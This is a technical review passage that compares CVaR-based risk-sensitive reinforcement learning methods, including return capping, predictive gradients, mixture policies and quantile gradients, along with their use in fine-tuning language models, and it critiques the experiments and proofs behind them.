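In both mazes the correct cap did worst, and training ended on the short path. Mead and colleagues attribute this to the short path being easier to discover and taking about half as many steps. With a high cap, shorter trips still earn more reward while the policy performs poorly, so the policy settles on the short path and stops exploring.

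Suppose that, early in training, the short path takes 25 steps and the long path takes 60. Their returns before any guard fee are −9 and −44. With a cap of −3.7, neither return reaches the cap, so the short path's average return is higher by 35 points minus the average fee of 6.4. With a cap of −151, both returns count as −151 unless the fee is enormous, so training does not push the policy away from the long path.

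The correct cap does favour the long path once the policy can follow both routes well. With the round figures, the long path's capped mean is then −3.7, against −7.9 for the short path. But by then the policy may never try the long path. The proof identifies the best policy but doesn't show whether gradient steps will reach it.

Almost every early episode falls below a cap of −3.7, so training starts at an effective risk level near 1. Soft risk starts the same way, and both favour the short path as a side effect. With the low floor, training starts at a level equal to the share of episodes that fail, which penalises failure without rewarding speed.

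But a lower floor isn't always better. In the betting game, the correct cap did best. With a floor of 0, early training gives no credit for finishing ahead, so it mainly teaches the policy to avoid losses. In Lunar Lander, the lowest floor didn't lead to consistent learning, perhaps because many poor landings already score above −128.

Mead and colleagues therefore used the risk-neutral policy's CVaR of 200 as the floor for their main Lunar Lander comparison. Learning that policy took another 400,000 environment steps, and they also show a curve that includes those steps.

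For a new task, we would start with a floor just above the return of the most common failure. If nearly all episodes then lie above the cap and the policy is still poor, the floor is too low. If the policy quickly settles on one route and stops trying others, the floor may be too high. We would try two or three values, because the best choice depends on how hard the safe behaviour is to discover.

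### Predicting whether an episode will end in the tail

*Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization via Predictive CVaR Policy Gradient* (Kim and Min, 2024) also turns CVaR into a sum of per-step rewards, but weights the rewards instead of capping them. Each reward's weight is the probability, estimated at that step, that the episode will end in the tail.

Let $Q_t$ be the probability that $R \le q$, given everything that has happened up to and including the reward $r_t$. For continuous returns,

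$$\alpha\,\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t Q_t\, r_t\right].$$

The CVaR times $\alpha$ equals the average of $R$ over all episodes, with $R$ set to 0 for episodes outside the tail. In this average, each reward is multiplied by 1 if its episode ends in the tail and by 0 otherwise. Replacing that 0 or 1 with its expected value at the time of the reward leaves the average unchanged.

Two maze episodes follow the same steps up to the guarded zone, where each has a 0.1 chance of ending in the tail. In one, the agent meets a guard and loses 60 points, which raises the probability to 1. In the other, it meets no guard and the probability drops to 0. GCVaR gives every action in the first episode a large negative weight and ignores the second episode. The predictive method gives the earlier rewards in both episodes a weight of 0.1, because the episodes were the same up to that point, and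 the weights differ only for rewards from the crossing onwards.

A predictor trained on completed episodes estimates the probabilities. Every step in an episode gets the same label, tail or not. If the policy depends only on the current state, the predictor needs just the time step, the next state and the distance between the running total and the threshold. Training updates the policy, the threshold and the predictor in parallel.

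Replacing an uncertain 0 or 1 with its average can make each weighted reward less noisy and never makes it noisier. Kim and Min point out that this doesn't guarantee a less noisy gradient, because the rewards in an episode depend on one another.

### The method depends on more than an accurate predictor

Kim and Min prove that their main update is unbiased for an objective in which the threshold and the predictor stay fixed, but the CVaR gradient also depends on how both change with the policy. Unlike the maximum form of CVaR, the weighted sum isn't flat as a function of the threshold at the quantile, so holding the threshold fixed adds bias.

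In the stalled Guarded Maze, for example, all the wandering episodes return −32 and count as the tail. Their rewards are negative, so the update pushes the policy away from wandering, which is an improvement on GCVaR's zero gradient. If we add 50 points to the last reward of every episode, the best policy stays the same, but the wandering episodes now have positive returns and the same update pushes the policy towards wandering.

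Kim and Min include two correction terms for the missing effects, each with a multiplier that the user sets. By our calculation, the multiplier for the threshold term should equal the threshold. In their main experiment, the threshold started at about 11 or 9, depending on the starting policy, but both multipliers were 0.3, so most of the threshold correction was missing.

Return capping avoids the problem of a poor tail predictor changing the objective. Without discounting, and with full returns after each action, its value function is only a baseline, so a poor value function makes the gradient noisier but doesn't bias it.

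### Evidence for the predictive method

The main experiment is a continuous version of Blackjack with $\alpha = 0.1$. The player draws random numbers between 0 and 4 and tries to get a high total without passing 21. Passing 21 carries a penalty of about 30. The policy has one parameter, roughly the total at which the player stops. The best value is about 14.2 for CVaR and between 16 and 17 for the mean.

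The predictive method reached the CVaR optimum faster than GCVaR from starting points on either side of it, so the bias did no visible harm in this game. Its gradient variance was also lower: 34 compared with GCVaR's 97 at the risk-neutral policy, and 6.7 compared with GCVaR's 25 at the CVaR-optimal policy. The two methods have different expected gradients, so part of the reduction in variance could reflect smaller updates.

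The comparison also put GCVaR at a disadvantage, because with 16 episodes per batch its tail contains two episodes, one of which has zero weight. The predictor had 12 parameters, which Kim and Min had already fitted to the starting policy. A neural network that had to learn the tail probabilities from scratch would need more data.

In their second experiment, an agent traded a pair of stocks every ten minutes, using 990 days of market data. The objective was the mean return plus 0.1 times the CVaR at $\alpha = 0.2$. The predictive method earned the highest cumulative return, but cumulative return is a poor measure of tail performance, and a result from a single price history could owe much to luck. After tuning, all three risk-averse methods used one episode per batch. GCVaR can't select a tail from one episode, so it could hardly be risk-averse.

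Luo and Delage later tested the method with neural networks, and it failed in a maze and in Lunar Lander. They blamed the maze failure on the difficulty of learning the predictor. The bias could be another reason.

Kim and Min (2026), in *Predictive CVaR Q-Learning*, extend the idea to Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action instead of following a policy gradient. They attribute CVaR's inefficiency to poor credit assignment for individual steps and poor exploration. This explanation fits our analysis of capping better than one based on the number of discarded episodes. Their method learns one function for the tail probability and another for the expected reward in the tail. It also starts episodes with randomly varied thresholds, so the agent sometimes acts boldly and sometimes cautiously.

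They tested it at $\alpha = 0.1$ in two small tasks, storing the learned values in tables:

| Task | Risk-neutral CVaR | Predictive Q-learning | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 1.96 | 2.45 | 2.50 |
| Grid with obstacles | −58.37 | −55.84 | −53.34 |

The method closed about 90% of the gap in the tree and half of it in the grid. The grid result also relied on pretraining with a risk-neutral policy. Without pretraining, the agent got stuck in poor behaviour even with the random thresholds, which Kim and Min identify as blindness to success.

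## Mixing in a risk-neutral policy or a quantile gradient

Kim and Min's Q-learning used a risk-neutral policy only for pretraining. A *mixture policy* keeps one in use throughout training and learns where to depart from it. Luo, Pan and colleagues propose this in *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization*. At each state, the probability of an action is

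$$\pi(a \mid s) = w(s)\,\pi'(a \mid s) + (1 - w(s))\,\pi^n(a \mid s),$$

where $\pi^n$ is the risk-neutral policy, $\pi'$ is an adjustable policy and $w(s)$ is a learned weight between 0 and 1. The idea is that many tasks call for caution only in some states. On a nearly empty highway, for example, a careful driver and an average one do much the same thing.

### How the parts learn

GCVaR updates $\pi'$ and $w$. The risk-neutral part learns offline, from a stored buffer of every episode so far, using implicit Q-learning (IQL). IQL estimates the value of each action and each state, then trains the policy to imitate stored actions, giving more weight to those whose estimated value is higher than the state's. In Lunar Lander, the IQL update runs once every 50 policy updates, on 200,000 stored steps.

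The mixture divides the credit for each action between its parts. Suppose $w = 0.5$, and the risk-neutral policy takes some action with probability 0.8 and the adjustable policy with probability 0.2. The combined probability is 0.5. The adjustable policy supplies 0.1 of that, so it gets one fifth of its usual score. If a sigmoid produces $w$, the score for the sigmoid's input is

$$\frac{(0.2 - 0.8) \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{0.5} = -0.3.$$

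In a tail episode with a GCVaR weight of −7, this contributes +2.1, which raises $w$. So when bad outcomes follow the risk-neutral policy's choices, the update gives the adjustable policy more control in those states.

The tail gradient still comes from only the worst $\alpha$ fraction of episodes, but the mixture also learns from the other episodes how to get a good average return, which helps when the tail is flat. If $\pi'$ still picks at random among four moves and $w = 0.5$, the mixture makes the risk-neutral policy's preferred move 62.5% of the time. In a small maze, that is often enough to reach the target in most episodes, so the worst returns are no longer all the same.

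### Where the two goals agree

The maze that Luo, Pan and colleagues used suits this design well. The short path takes 9 steps and crosses a cell whose reward has a standard deviation of 30, while the safe path takes 11. A risk-neutral policy that starts one cell along the safe path continues along it, so only the first choice has to change. After training, $w$ was high only around the starting cell.

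The safe path lowers the mean return by 2 points, but avoiding the noisy cell raises the return in the worst tenth of episodes by about 53 points. However, the mixture was given the best risk-neutral policy in advance, while GCVaR started from nothing. The result therefore shows that a tail gradient can correct a good policy where it needs correcting, but not that the mixture can find a good policy by itself.

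In the other tasks, the risk-neutral part learned during training. Luo, Pan and colleagues ran ten seeds per task and present the results as curves, without final scores:

| Task | $\alpha$ | Episodes per update | Episodes with non-zero GCVaR weight | Outcome for the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 0.1 | 50 | At most 4 | Takes the safe path, where GCVaR fails |
| Lunar Lander | 0.1 | 30 | At most 2 | Matches the risk-neutral return and lands more often on the safe side |
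| Two walking robots | 0.2 | 15 | At most 2 | Walks away from the noisy region, while GCVaR stays near the start |
| Driving | 0.05 | 80 | At most 3 | Beats GCVaR, slightly behind CeSoR |

GCVaR had very few tail episodes to learn from in these batches. With the 20 or more per batch that we recommended earlier, it might have closed part of the gap, although larger batches would not have helped in the maze.

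In the driving experiments, Luo, Pan and colleagues ran CeSoR's original code on ten seeds, and it beat GCVaR in both the mean and the tail. This partly answers our earlier worry that CeSoR's results might depend on the seed, though these runs used $\alpha = 0.05$ instead of 0.01. Adding soft risk to the mixture sped up early learning without changing the final mean return. Adding all of CeSoR brought the mixture roughly level with CeSoR alone.

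### Where they conflict

The noisy rewards in the Lunar Lander and robot tasks average zero, so they make no difference to a risk-neutral policy. In Lunar Lander, the risk-neutral part of the mixture favored neither side, so the tail gradient only had to shift the policy toward one of them.

Mead and colleagues tested the mixture in their version of Lunar Lander, where a bonus averaging 70 points for landing on the right makes improving the mean return conflict with improving the tail. The mixture converged to the risk-neutral policy. They argue that the risk-neutral part interferes with learning the cautious policy when the two policies directly oppose each other.

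A mixture can represent any cautious policy by setting $w$ to 1, so the obstacle must lie in the training. We see two likely causes:

- The mixture chooses between its parts at every step. A lander that follows one policy towards the left on half of its steps and another towards the right on the other half may land badly on both sides. Intermediate values of $w$ can then have a worse CVaR than either extreme.
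- The gradient for $w$ contains the factor $w(1-w)$, which is 0.25 at $w = 0.5$ but only about 0.02 at $w = 0.02$. Once the risk-neutral part takes over, the mixture is slow to leave it.

But the test changed two things at once. Mead and colleagues mixed in a risk-neutral policy they had already trained, instead of training one alongside the rest. Luo, Pan and colleagues had tried something similar without the 70-point bonus. They trained a deep Q-network for 3,000 episodes, froze it, and then trained the rest of the mixture. The rate of safe landings was suboptimal, which they attribute to such a network being trained mostly on states along the best trajectories, so that it may choose poor actions near the safe ones.

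We still expect the conflict to matter, because IQL would also learn to land on the right if that gave a higher average return. A run with both the bonus and an IQL component would show whether the conflict matters. Before using a mixture on a new task, we would start the risk-neutral policy from several states along a known safe route. If it stays safe, as it does in the maze, the mixture has little to unlearn. If it heads back towards the risk, we would choose another method.

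### Giving quantiles their own value function

Luo and Delage look for the extra training signal in the tail itself. CVaR is the average of the quantiles at levels between 0 and $\alpha$, so they write the objective as a weighted sum of two equal quantities:

$$(1-\omega)\,\text{CVaR}_\alpha(R) + \omega\,\mathbb{E}_{\beta \sim U[0,\alpha]}\left[q_\beta(R)\right].$$

Here $q_\beta$ is the $\beta$-quantile, and $U[0,\alpha]$ means that $\beta$ is uniform between 0 and $\alpha$. The sum equals the CVaR for any weight $\omega$. This form is useful because quantiles, unlike the CVaR of whole episodes, satisfy a recursion like the one used in ordinary RL.

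In ordinary RL that recursion is the *Bellman equation*. The value of a state is the average of the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state:

$$v(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma\,v(s')\right].$$

This lets an algorithm learn from a single step, without waiting for the episode to end. For a fixed policy, the quantile version is

$$v(s,\beta) = \beta\text{-quantile of } \left(r + \gamma\,v(s',u)\right), \qquad u \sim U[0,1].$$

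The value function $v(s,\beta)$ now gives the $\beta$-quantile of the return from $s$. Picking a level $u$ at random and looking up its quantile at the next state $s'$ gives a random return from $s'$. Adding the reward $r$ gives a random return from $s$, and $v(s,\beta)$ is the $\beta$-quantile of these returns. Luo and Delage build on a version by Hau and colleagues that also picks the best action separately for each level.

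The training rule is *quantile regression*. It raises the estimate of the quantile at level $\beta$ by a small step times $\beta$ when a sampled target lies above it, and lowers it by the same step times $1-\beta$ when the target lies below. Every transition, including those from successful episodes, updates the estimates at every level. The network has ten outputs, for levels 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. The first output is the lowest quantile, and each later one adds a positive amount to the quantile before it, so the quantiles stay in order.

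### Following a level through an episode

A quantile level chosen at the start of an episode no longer fits once some rewards have arrived. Suppose a policy takes the short path of the Guarded Maze half the time and the long path otherwise. With the earlier round figures, the 5% quantile of its return is −12.2. After the policy chooses the short path, 10% of returns fall below −12.2, so the level rises to 10%. After it chooses the long path, even the worst return is above −12.2, so the level drops to the lowest available.

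The algorithm repeats this adjustment at every step. It subtracts the reward from the current quantile value to get the return still needed, then looks up the lowest level whose predicted quantile at the next state is at least that high. The level therefore rises after a bad reward and falls after a good one.

The level then determines the *advantage* of the action:

$$A = \beta - P\left(r + \gamma\,v(s',u) < v(s,\beta)\right).$$

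After an average action, the return falls below the $\beta$-quantile with probability $\beta$, so the action's advantage is zero. In the maze example at $\beta = 0.05$, the short path has an advantage of $0.05 - 0.10 = -0.05$, and the long path has an advantage of $0.05 - 0 = 0.05$. The long-path episodes, which GCVaR ignores, now directly increase the probability of the long path.

One full update goes as follows:

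1. Run $N$ episodes with the current policy. At the start of each, draw a level from $U[0,\alpha]$ and round it to one of the ten available levels.
2. After each step, compute the return still needed and find the new level.
3. Compute the GCVaR gradient $g_1$ from the whole-episode returns.
4. Compute the advantage of each action, averaged over forecasts that look one step ahead, two steps ahead and so on. Multiply each advantage by the action's score, add up the products within each episode, and average over episodes to get $g_2$.
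5. Move the policy parameters in the direction $(1-\omega)g_1 + \omega g_2$.
6. Update the value function at all levels by quantile regression.

The trained policy doesn't need the levels or the value function, since it depends only on the current state.

### What the quantile term contributes

The objective equals CVaR for every $\omega$, but the update doesn't quite follow its gradient. If we use full returns and exact levels, the expected contribution of level $\beta$ is the gradient of $q_\beta$ multiplied by the density of returns at that quantile. Returns are usually sparse in the far tail, so the worst outcomes get less weight than they should. With exponential losses, the density is proportional to $\beta$, so the 1% level gets one fifth the weight of the 5% level. The size of a large loss also matters less than it should, because the advantage depends only on whether a return falls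 below the quantile.

The main gain in data comes from the value function. It can mark an action as dangerous when the action leads to a state where other episodes went wrong, even if this episode ended well, so near misses also contribute to the gradient.

Luo and Delage say that the quantile term overcomes blindness to success because it captures good episodes. This explanation is right when returns in the tail vary, but it is harder to apply when they are all equal. If the worst 90% of episodes all return −32, every quantile below the 90% level is −32, and a small change in the policy changes none of them. The exact gradient of the quantile term is then zero, as is GCVaR's.

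We suspect that rounding the level helps the method escape flat tails. In the short-path example, the exact level is 0.10, but the available levels are 0.05 and 0.15. The algorithm uses the higher one, whose quantile is 0.8, so the target jumps by 13 points. In a flat tail, similar jumps would make failed episodes miss their targets, while successful ones would still meet them. Errors in the network's predictions could also break the ties. We could easily test this with a version that has hundreds of levels, which should escape flat tails less reliably if we are right.

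The number of levels also limits how small $\alpha$ can be. At $\alpha = 0.1$, every starting level rounds to 0.05, so the supposed average over the tail is a single quantile, which doesn't reflect how bad the returns below it are. At $\alpha = 0.01$, the starting level would still be 0.05, which is five times too high. We would use at least 100 levels in that case, even though this would reduce the rounding.

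The two gradients can also differ greatly in scale. In a batch of 20 with $\alpha = 0.1$, at most one episode has a non-zero GCVaR weight. If its return is 30 points below the quantile, each of its actions gets a weight of $-30/(0.1 \times 20) = -15$. The quantile term gives an action a weight of at most $1/20 = 0.05$, which is 300 times smaller. With $\omega = 0.5$, the quantile term would therefore affect the policy mainly when the GCVaR gradient is zero. The GCVaR gradient is often zero in a maze, but the quantile term's benefit in Lunar Lander is harder to explain, unless the code rescales the terms in a way that the published algorithm omits. We would log the norms of both gradients and rescale the returns if one dominates.

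### What remains unproven

The strongest proofs cover a version in which the policy also takes the level as an input. With a slightly smoothed loss, repeated updates of its value function converge to a unique solution. If the policy is a softmax over finitely many actions, rewards are bounded and steps are small enough, a policy update never lowers any quantile value.

Luo and Delage dropped the level from the policy's input because acting on it requires an accurate value function at run time, which is hard to achieve with a neural network. For the version they use, they prove the weaker result that the best policy for a given quantile maximises the expected advantage if the value function already belongs to that policy. The proof assumes that the best policy is unique and depends only on the current state.

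Luo and Delage acknowledge that it is an open question whether training gets there from an arbitrary policy and value function. Their safeguard is to let $\omega$ fall to zero, after which the algorithm is GCVaR and has the same local guarantee. They did this in two of their three tasks. In the maze, their clearest success, $\omega$ stayed at 0.5, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

### The 2026 comparison

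Luo and Delage compared their method with GCVaR, the mixture, return capping and Kim and Min's predictive policy gradient. They ran each method with ten seeds and 20 episodes per update. The risk level was 0.1 in the maze and 0.2 in the other two tasks. Each of those two tasks has a region with zero-mean noise that a cautious policy should avoid.

| Method | Maze | Lunar Lander | Inverted Pendulum |
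|---|---|---|---|
| GCVaR | Fails | Learns slowly | Learns slowly, but avoids the noise |
| Predictive gradient | Improves, then fails | Fails | High return, but doesn't reliably avoid the noise |
| Return capping | High return, but some seeds miss the safe path | High return quickly, but less consistent about landing on the safe side | High return, but doesn't reliably avoid the noise |
| Mixture | Not tested | Slightly better than GCVaR | Faster than GCVaR, slower than the rest |
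| Quantile gradient | Quickly settles on the safe path | Highest CVaR, nearly always lands on the safe side | High return, and avoids the noise |

The quantile gradient is the only method that did well in all three tasks. Luo and Delage did not test the mixture in the maze because it would have started with the optimal risk-neutral policy. They searched over five learning rates for the policy and several for the value functions, which made the comparison fairer to GCVaR than the CeSoR experiments were.

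### How fair the comparison is

Luo and Delage excluded CeSoR because it needs control over the environment. That is reasonable for someone who lacks such control, but it means we don't know which method is better when a simulator is available. The driving results for the mixture suggest that CeSoR would have been a strong competitor.

Luo and Delage tested return capping in a less favourable setting. In the maze, they fixed the cap at 0, the best policy's quantile. That choice did worst as a minimum cap in the mazes of Mead and colleagues, which may explain why some seeds missed the safe path in Luo and Delage's maze. In the other two tasks, Luo and Delage chose the cap from four values between 230 and 290, all above the 200 that Mead and colleagues used as the minimum cap in their main Lunar Lander comparison.

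They also trained capping without PPO's clipping, so that clipping would not confound the comparison of objectives. We therefore can't tell from the results how capping performs in the form its inventors recommend.

The small batches put GCVaR at a disadvantage, since at most one episode counted toward each update in the maze and three in the other tasks. The quantile method uses the same noisy GCVaR gradient as one of its two terms, so the comparison shows that the second term helps when episodes are scarce, but not how much of that advantage would remain with 200 or 400 episodes per update.

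The quantile method used a different schedule for $\omega$ in each task. In Lunar Lander, $\omega$ stayed at 0.5 for the first 40% of training and then fell linearly to zero. In the pendulum task, it dropped to zero after the first quarter of training, and the rest was plain GCVaR. This suggests that the quantile term mainly helps to get training started in that task. But the comparison doesn't include a run with the quantile term alone or test other schedules, so we can't tell how sensitive the results are to $\omega$.

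The mean and the tail don't conflict strongly in any of the three tasks. The noise averages zero in Lunar Lander and the pendulum task, and the safe path in the maze is only two steps longer. Mead and colleagues' harder versions of the maze and Lunar Lander would be a better test.

We know of no independent replication of the quantile method. Yudong Luo is the first author of both papers, and the only outside test of the mixture we know of is by Mead and colleagues, where it failed. We would treat the quantile gradient as promising for tasks without a controllable simulator, and run it alongside GCVaR with larger batches and capping with a lower floor.

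## Applying tail-focused training to language models

Researchers developed the methods described so far on mazes, vehicles and simulated robots. Developers also use reinforcement learning to fine-tune language models. In that setting, an episode is one response to a prompt, and each action adds a token (a word or part of a word).

The return is the reward for the finished response. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it comes from a reward model, a second network that predicts which responses people would prefer. In mathematics and programming, an automatic check can give 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Trainers often subtract a penalty for drifting away from a reference model:

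$$G = r(x,y) - \lambda \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty.

The prompt serves as the context. Unlike the guard in the maze, the prompt is visible to the policy, so the policy can respond differently to hard and easy prompts.

### Hard prompts and bad samples

"The worst 5% of responses" can mean the 5% with the lowest rewards when responses to all prompts are pooled, or the worst 5% of possible responses to each prompt, with their rewards then averaged over prompts.

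Suppose a tenth of prompts are hostile and their responses get rewards spread evenly between −4 and 2, while responses to the rest get rewards spread evenly between 4 and 10. If the tail is the worst 5% of all responses pooled together, it contains only responses to hostile prompts, with rewards below −1. If it is the worst 5% for each prompt, nine tenths of the selected responses are to ordinary prompts, with rewards between 4 and 4.3. Training on the pooled tail therefore teaches the model to cope with hard prompts, while training on separate tails teaches it to avoid occasional bad answers to any prompt, including an easy one.

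Pooling requires rewards that are comparable between prompts, and reward models don't guarantee this. They usually learn from pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the standard training formula uses only the difference between the two rewards, so adding 5 to every reward for one prompt would not change how well the model fits the data. A pooled tail could therefore select a prompt because of an arbitrary offset, while a separate tail for each prompt is unaffected.

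### Pass/fail rewards

If a response fails with probability $p$, and rewards are 0 or 1, CVaR has the same form as in the earlier choice between two actions:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{p}{\alpha}\right).$$

At a 3% failure rate and $\alpha = 0.05$, the worst five responses in a hundred contain three failures and two successes, so CVaR is 0.4. Once the failure rate reaches 5%, CVaR is 0 and its gradient vanishes, which is the simplest kind of tail barrier.

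When the failure rate is below 5%, the quantile is 1, so each failure gets a weight of −20 and each success gets 0. This is the ordinary policy gradient with a baseline of 1, multiplied by 20. For a single prompt, CVaR therefore either stops training or takes larger steps in the usual direction. Over many prompts, it trains only on those that the model already answers correctly more than 95% of the time. This might make a good model more reliable, but it can't teach the model to solve problems it usually fails.

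The small number of responses per prompt is another obstacle. At $\alpha = 0.05$, a group of 16 responses contains 0.8 tail responses on average, and 44% of groups contain none. GCVaR needs more than 20 responses at this level to produce any update, and getting the 20 tail responses we recommended earlier would take 400 responses per prompt.

### Risk-averse RLHF

Pooling prompts avoids the need for such large groups. *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) draws 128 prompts per update, generates one response to each, and applies PPO to the responses with the lowest returns. Its algorithm, RA-RLHF, uses a soft-risk schedule that keeps the whole batch for 30 updates, then gradually reduces the share to 40% for film reviews or 20% for Wikipedia comments.

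They start from a model already fine-tuned on positive or non-toxic text. In the review task, the model continues the opening of a review and earns reward for positive sentiment. In the other two tasks, it continues comments or web text and earns reward for avoiding toxicity. The base models were GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-J (2021), so these results are now mainly of historical interest.

The table compares ordinary RLHF with RA-RLHF. The tail reward is the average reward of responses to the worst prompts. Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts ordinary positive or non-toxic text, so lower perplexity is better.

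| Task and model | Runs | Tail reward | Average reward | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, GPT-2 | 3 | −1.16 → −0.44 | – | 44.3 → 47.4 |
| Reviews, GPT-J | 1 | −1.51 → −1.11 | 1.01 → 1.24 | 22.1 → 23.0 |
| Wikipedia comments, GPT-2 | 3 | 1.69 → 2.06 | – | – |
| Web text, GPT-2 | 1 | 2.44 → 2.83 | 4.29 → 4.58 | 147 → 155 |

The tail improved in every task, but perplexity rose by 4% to 7%. The average reward also rose, which is odd because ordinary RLHF is designed to maximize the average. RA-RLHF probably moved the model further from the reference model. Chaudhary and colleagues attribute the higher perplexity to more aggressive adjustments. Ordinary RLHF with a weaker penalty might have achieved some of the same gains, so we would want to compare the two methods at equal distance from the reference model.

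The experiment also provides little evidence about the target risk level, because the schedule reached it only after 95% of training. In the review task, that left about 10 of the 194 updates at the target level. PPO's value function learned only from the selected responses, which introduces the bias we described for CVaR-PPO.

### A threshold for each prompt

*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) takes a separate tail for each prompt. It uses the maximum form of CVaR and trains a second network to predict the threshold from the prompt and the risk level. What this network learns from one prompt can carry over to similar prompts, so the method doesn't have to estimate a quantile from each group separately.

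Their derivation also shows that the drift penalty requires an additional weight of $-\lambda/\alpha$ on each tail response. The penalty contains the response's log-probability, so a policy update changes the return $G$ of a response as well as how often it occurs. The change in $G$ averages to zero over all responses, as in ordinary RLHF, but not over the tail alone.

The policy takes $\alpha$ as an input, so a user can choose the risk level after training. Liu and colleagues compared this policy with RA-RLHF policies trained at fixed risk levels. The next table shows CVaR for Pythia-70M, a very small model from 2023, on two of their tasks: avoiding harmful answers and continuing film reviews.

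| Training | Harm, worst 20% | Harm, worst 80% | Reviews, worst 20% | Reviews, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed $\alpha = 0.1$ | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Fixed $\alpha = 0.5$ | 5.75 | 9.10 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Fixed $\alpha = 0.9$ | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| One adjustable policy | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

On the reviews, training at 0.1 produced the expected trade-off. It more than doubled the score in the worst fifth and lowered it by 0.10 over the worst 80%, though that drop could be chance because the standard deviation across five runs was about 0.25. In the harm task, training at 0.1 was better even over the worst 80%, where a policy trained at 0.9 should have the advantage. This suggests that the 0.9 policy's training was incomplete.

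When they trained a separate policy for each level, the maximum-form update usually beat RA-RLHF's selection of the lowest returns. This is some evidence for following the CVaR gradient properly instead of applying PPO to the tail. They also ran experiments with Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which dates from 2024. We know of no published test of lower-tail fine-tuning on a larger model, so we don't know how well it works for current flagship models.

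### RiskPO and bundles of questions

Reasoning models usually train on pass/fail rewards. A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to each question. It weights each answer by its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If every answer is wrong, all the weights are zero.

Ren, Jiang and colleagues (2025) try to avoid this in *RiskPO* by adding up rewards from different questions. They sample ten answers to each of five questions and form ten bundles, each with one answer per question. A bundle's reward is its number of correct answers, from 0 to 5, and its five answers all get the same weight.

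The objective counts the worst 20% of bundles one and a half times, the next 60% once, and the best 20% not at all. This equals

$$0.1\,\text{CVaR}_{0.2} + 0.8\,\text{CVaR}_{0.8},$$

so most of the emphasis is on a mild risk level. If half of all answers are correct, the 20% and 80% quantiles are 2 and 3. A bundle with no correct answers then gets a weight of −4, one with a single correct answer gets −2.5, one with two gets −1, and the others get 0.

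Ren and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model from 2025 and tested it on six difficult mathematics benchmarks. They used Qwen models for easier mathematics and for geometry problems with images.

| Test, % correct on one attempt | GRPO | DAPO | RiskPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six hard mathematics benchmarks | 40.4 | 43.9 | 46.7 |
| Average of two easier mathematics benchmarks | 66.6 | 67.8 | 68.3 |
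| Programming | 25.8 | 26.2 | 26.8 |
| Geometry with images | 53.7 | 54.3 | 54.5 |

RiskPO scored 2.8 points higher on hard mathematics than DAPO, an improved version of GRPO. This lead is less reliable than it looks, because 60% of it comes from three problems. Two of the six benchmarks are competition exams with 30 problems each, and RiskPO solved 20 of those 60 problems while DAPO solved 17.

On the easier mathematics, the average score was 65.8 without bundling, 68.3 with bundles of five, and 66.7 with bundles of ten. Ren and colleagues attribute the gains to the objective's extra emphasis on hard questions.

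We doubt this explanation. When questions are drawn at random, the chance that any answer in a bundle is correct equals the average pass rate over the training set. The bundle's reward therefore follows a binomial distribution that depends on the policy only through this average, so a policy can't improve the CVaR of the bundles without also improving the average pass rate.

The same holds for individual updates. In the example with half of the answers correct, a correct answer raises its bundle's weight by 0.84 on average, whether the question is easy or hard. For a question that the model never answers correctly, the weight depends only on the other four answers, which give no information about how to solve it, so the update is no longer zero but averages to zero.

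With fixed quantiles and no clipping, the expected update points in the same direction as the ordinary policy gradient. The gains over GRPO could come from dropping the division by the standard deviation, from a different clipping rule, or from noise that keeps the answers varied. A simple control would keep the bundles but weight each by its number of correct answers minus the average.

Bundling five answers to the *same* question would bring back the intended emphasis, because the worst bundles would then mostly come from hard questions. We don't know of anyone who has tried it. Questions the model never solves would still give no useful signal.

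### Training on the best responses

Other researchers emphasise the upper tail, because rare good responses can show the model something new. Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, propose TailRL, which maximises

$$\int_0^1 \log P(r > \tau)\,d\tau$$

for rewards between 0 and 1. The logarithm divides the gradient at each threshold $\tau$ by the probability of exceeding it, so the rarest rewards count most. In practice, the responses above a threshold share one unit of credit. With rewards of 0, 0.2, 0.2 and 1, the best response gets a weight of 0.87 and the two middle ones get 0.07 each, before subtracting the average. Its advantage over them is 13 to 1, compared with 5 to 1 for the raw rewards.

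For pass/fail rewards, TailRL maximises the logarithm of the pass rate. The table shows how much each objective gains per unit of improvement in the pass rate on one prompt:

| Current pass rate | Mean reward | CVaR at $\alpha = 0.05$ | TailRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 0 | 100 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 97% | 1 | 20 | 1.03 |

An upper tail among the responses to one prompt thus favours hard prompts, as a lower tail across prompts does. RiskPO and TailRL share the aim of learning more from hard problems, although one calls itself risk-averse and the other rewards rare successes. (With 16 responses per prompt, TailRL's multiplier can't exceed 16.)

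The clearest results come from training models to make programs run faster. Ramasubramanian and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small 2025 model, with a reward equal to the speedup, or zero if the new program gave wrong output. Copying the input program earned a safe reward of 1. At the start of training, 74% of attempts gave wrong output and only 2% were both correct and faster.

GRPO and RLOO, a similar mean-based method, learned to copy the input program. Over 98% of their programs were correct, but their mean reward stayed just below 1. TailRL produced more incorrect programs but reached a mean reward of 2.92. Its best of 1,024 attempts averaged a 7.7-fold speedup, while the best attempts of the other two methods were no faster than the input. TailRL achieved a higher mean reward even though GRPO and RLOO are designed to maximise the mean, so here training on the upper tail helped the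 model explore.

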